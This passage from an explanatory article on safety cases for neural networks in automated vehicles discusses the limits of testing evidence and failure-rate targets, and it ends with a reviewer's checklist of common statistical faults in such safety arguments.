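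The comparison with aircraft is less convincing for a neural network, because evidence about its development is weaker. Thomas and Conrad explain that engineers cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters in the network, and cannot rely on code coverage to judge their tests, since one random image can run nearly all of the code. Thomas and Conrad therefore expect learned components to reach only the lower levels of safety integrity on their own, and look to conventional checks, different networks and map data to reach the higher ones.

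Both sides are right about different parts of the tree. Developers can directly test a limit of around 0.001 per encounter, and reviewers should insist that they do. The argument from that limit to 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour depends on the rest of the vehicle and on limited early use, and it needs its own evidence, especially about failures that defeat several safeguards at once.

### A reviewer's checklist

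| Fault | Sign in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The target is per encounter or per kilometre, but the test result is per image |
| Missing uncertainty | A percentage appears without the number of trials and failures |
| Dependent trials | The report counts images but not drives or encounters |
| Unplanned extension | The test is longer than in the dated plan, or there is no dated plan |
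| Tuning on the test set | Known failures disappear one by one between versions |
| Changed limit | The results table uses a looser limit than the requirement |
| Unrepresentative test | Nobody has compared the mix of conditions in the test with the mix on the road |
| Label errors ignored | The claimed failure probability is lower than the label error rate, with no correction |
| Error allowance used twice | Several 95% bounds lead to a conclusion "with 95% confidence" |
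| Convenient prior | The prior belief is just high enough for the claim to pass, or comes from the same test |
| Assumed independence | The joint failure probability is exactly the product of the separate ones |
| Untested monitor | The team measured the monitor on the data it used to set the threshold, or left out false alarms |
| Unsupported simulation | The interval shrinks with more simulated runs, but there are no matching real encounters |
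| Outdated evidence | The software version or camera in the test differs from the one in the car |
| Empty field record | "No reported failures" appears without an estimate of how many go unrecorded |
| Hidden assumption | The final confidence equals the statistical confidence, as if every assumption were certain |
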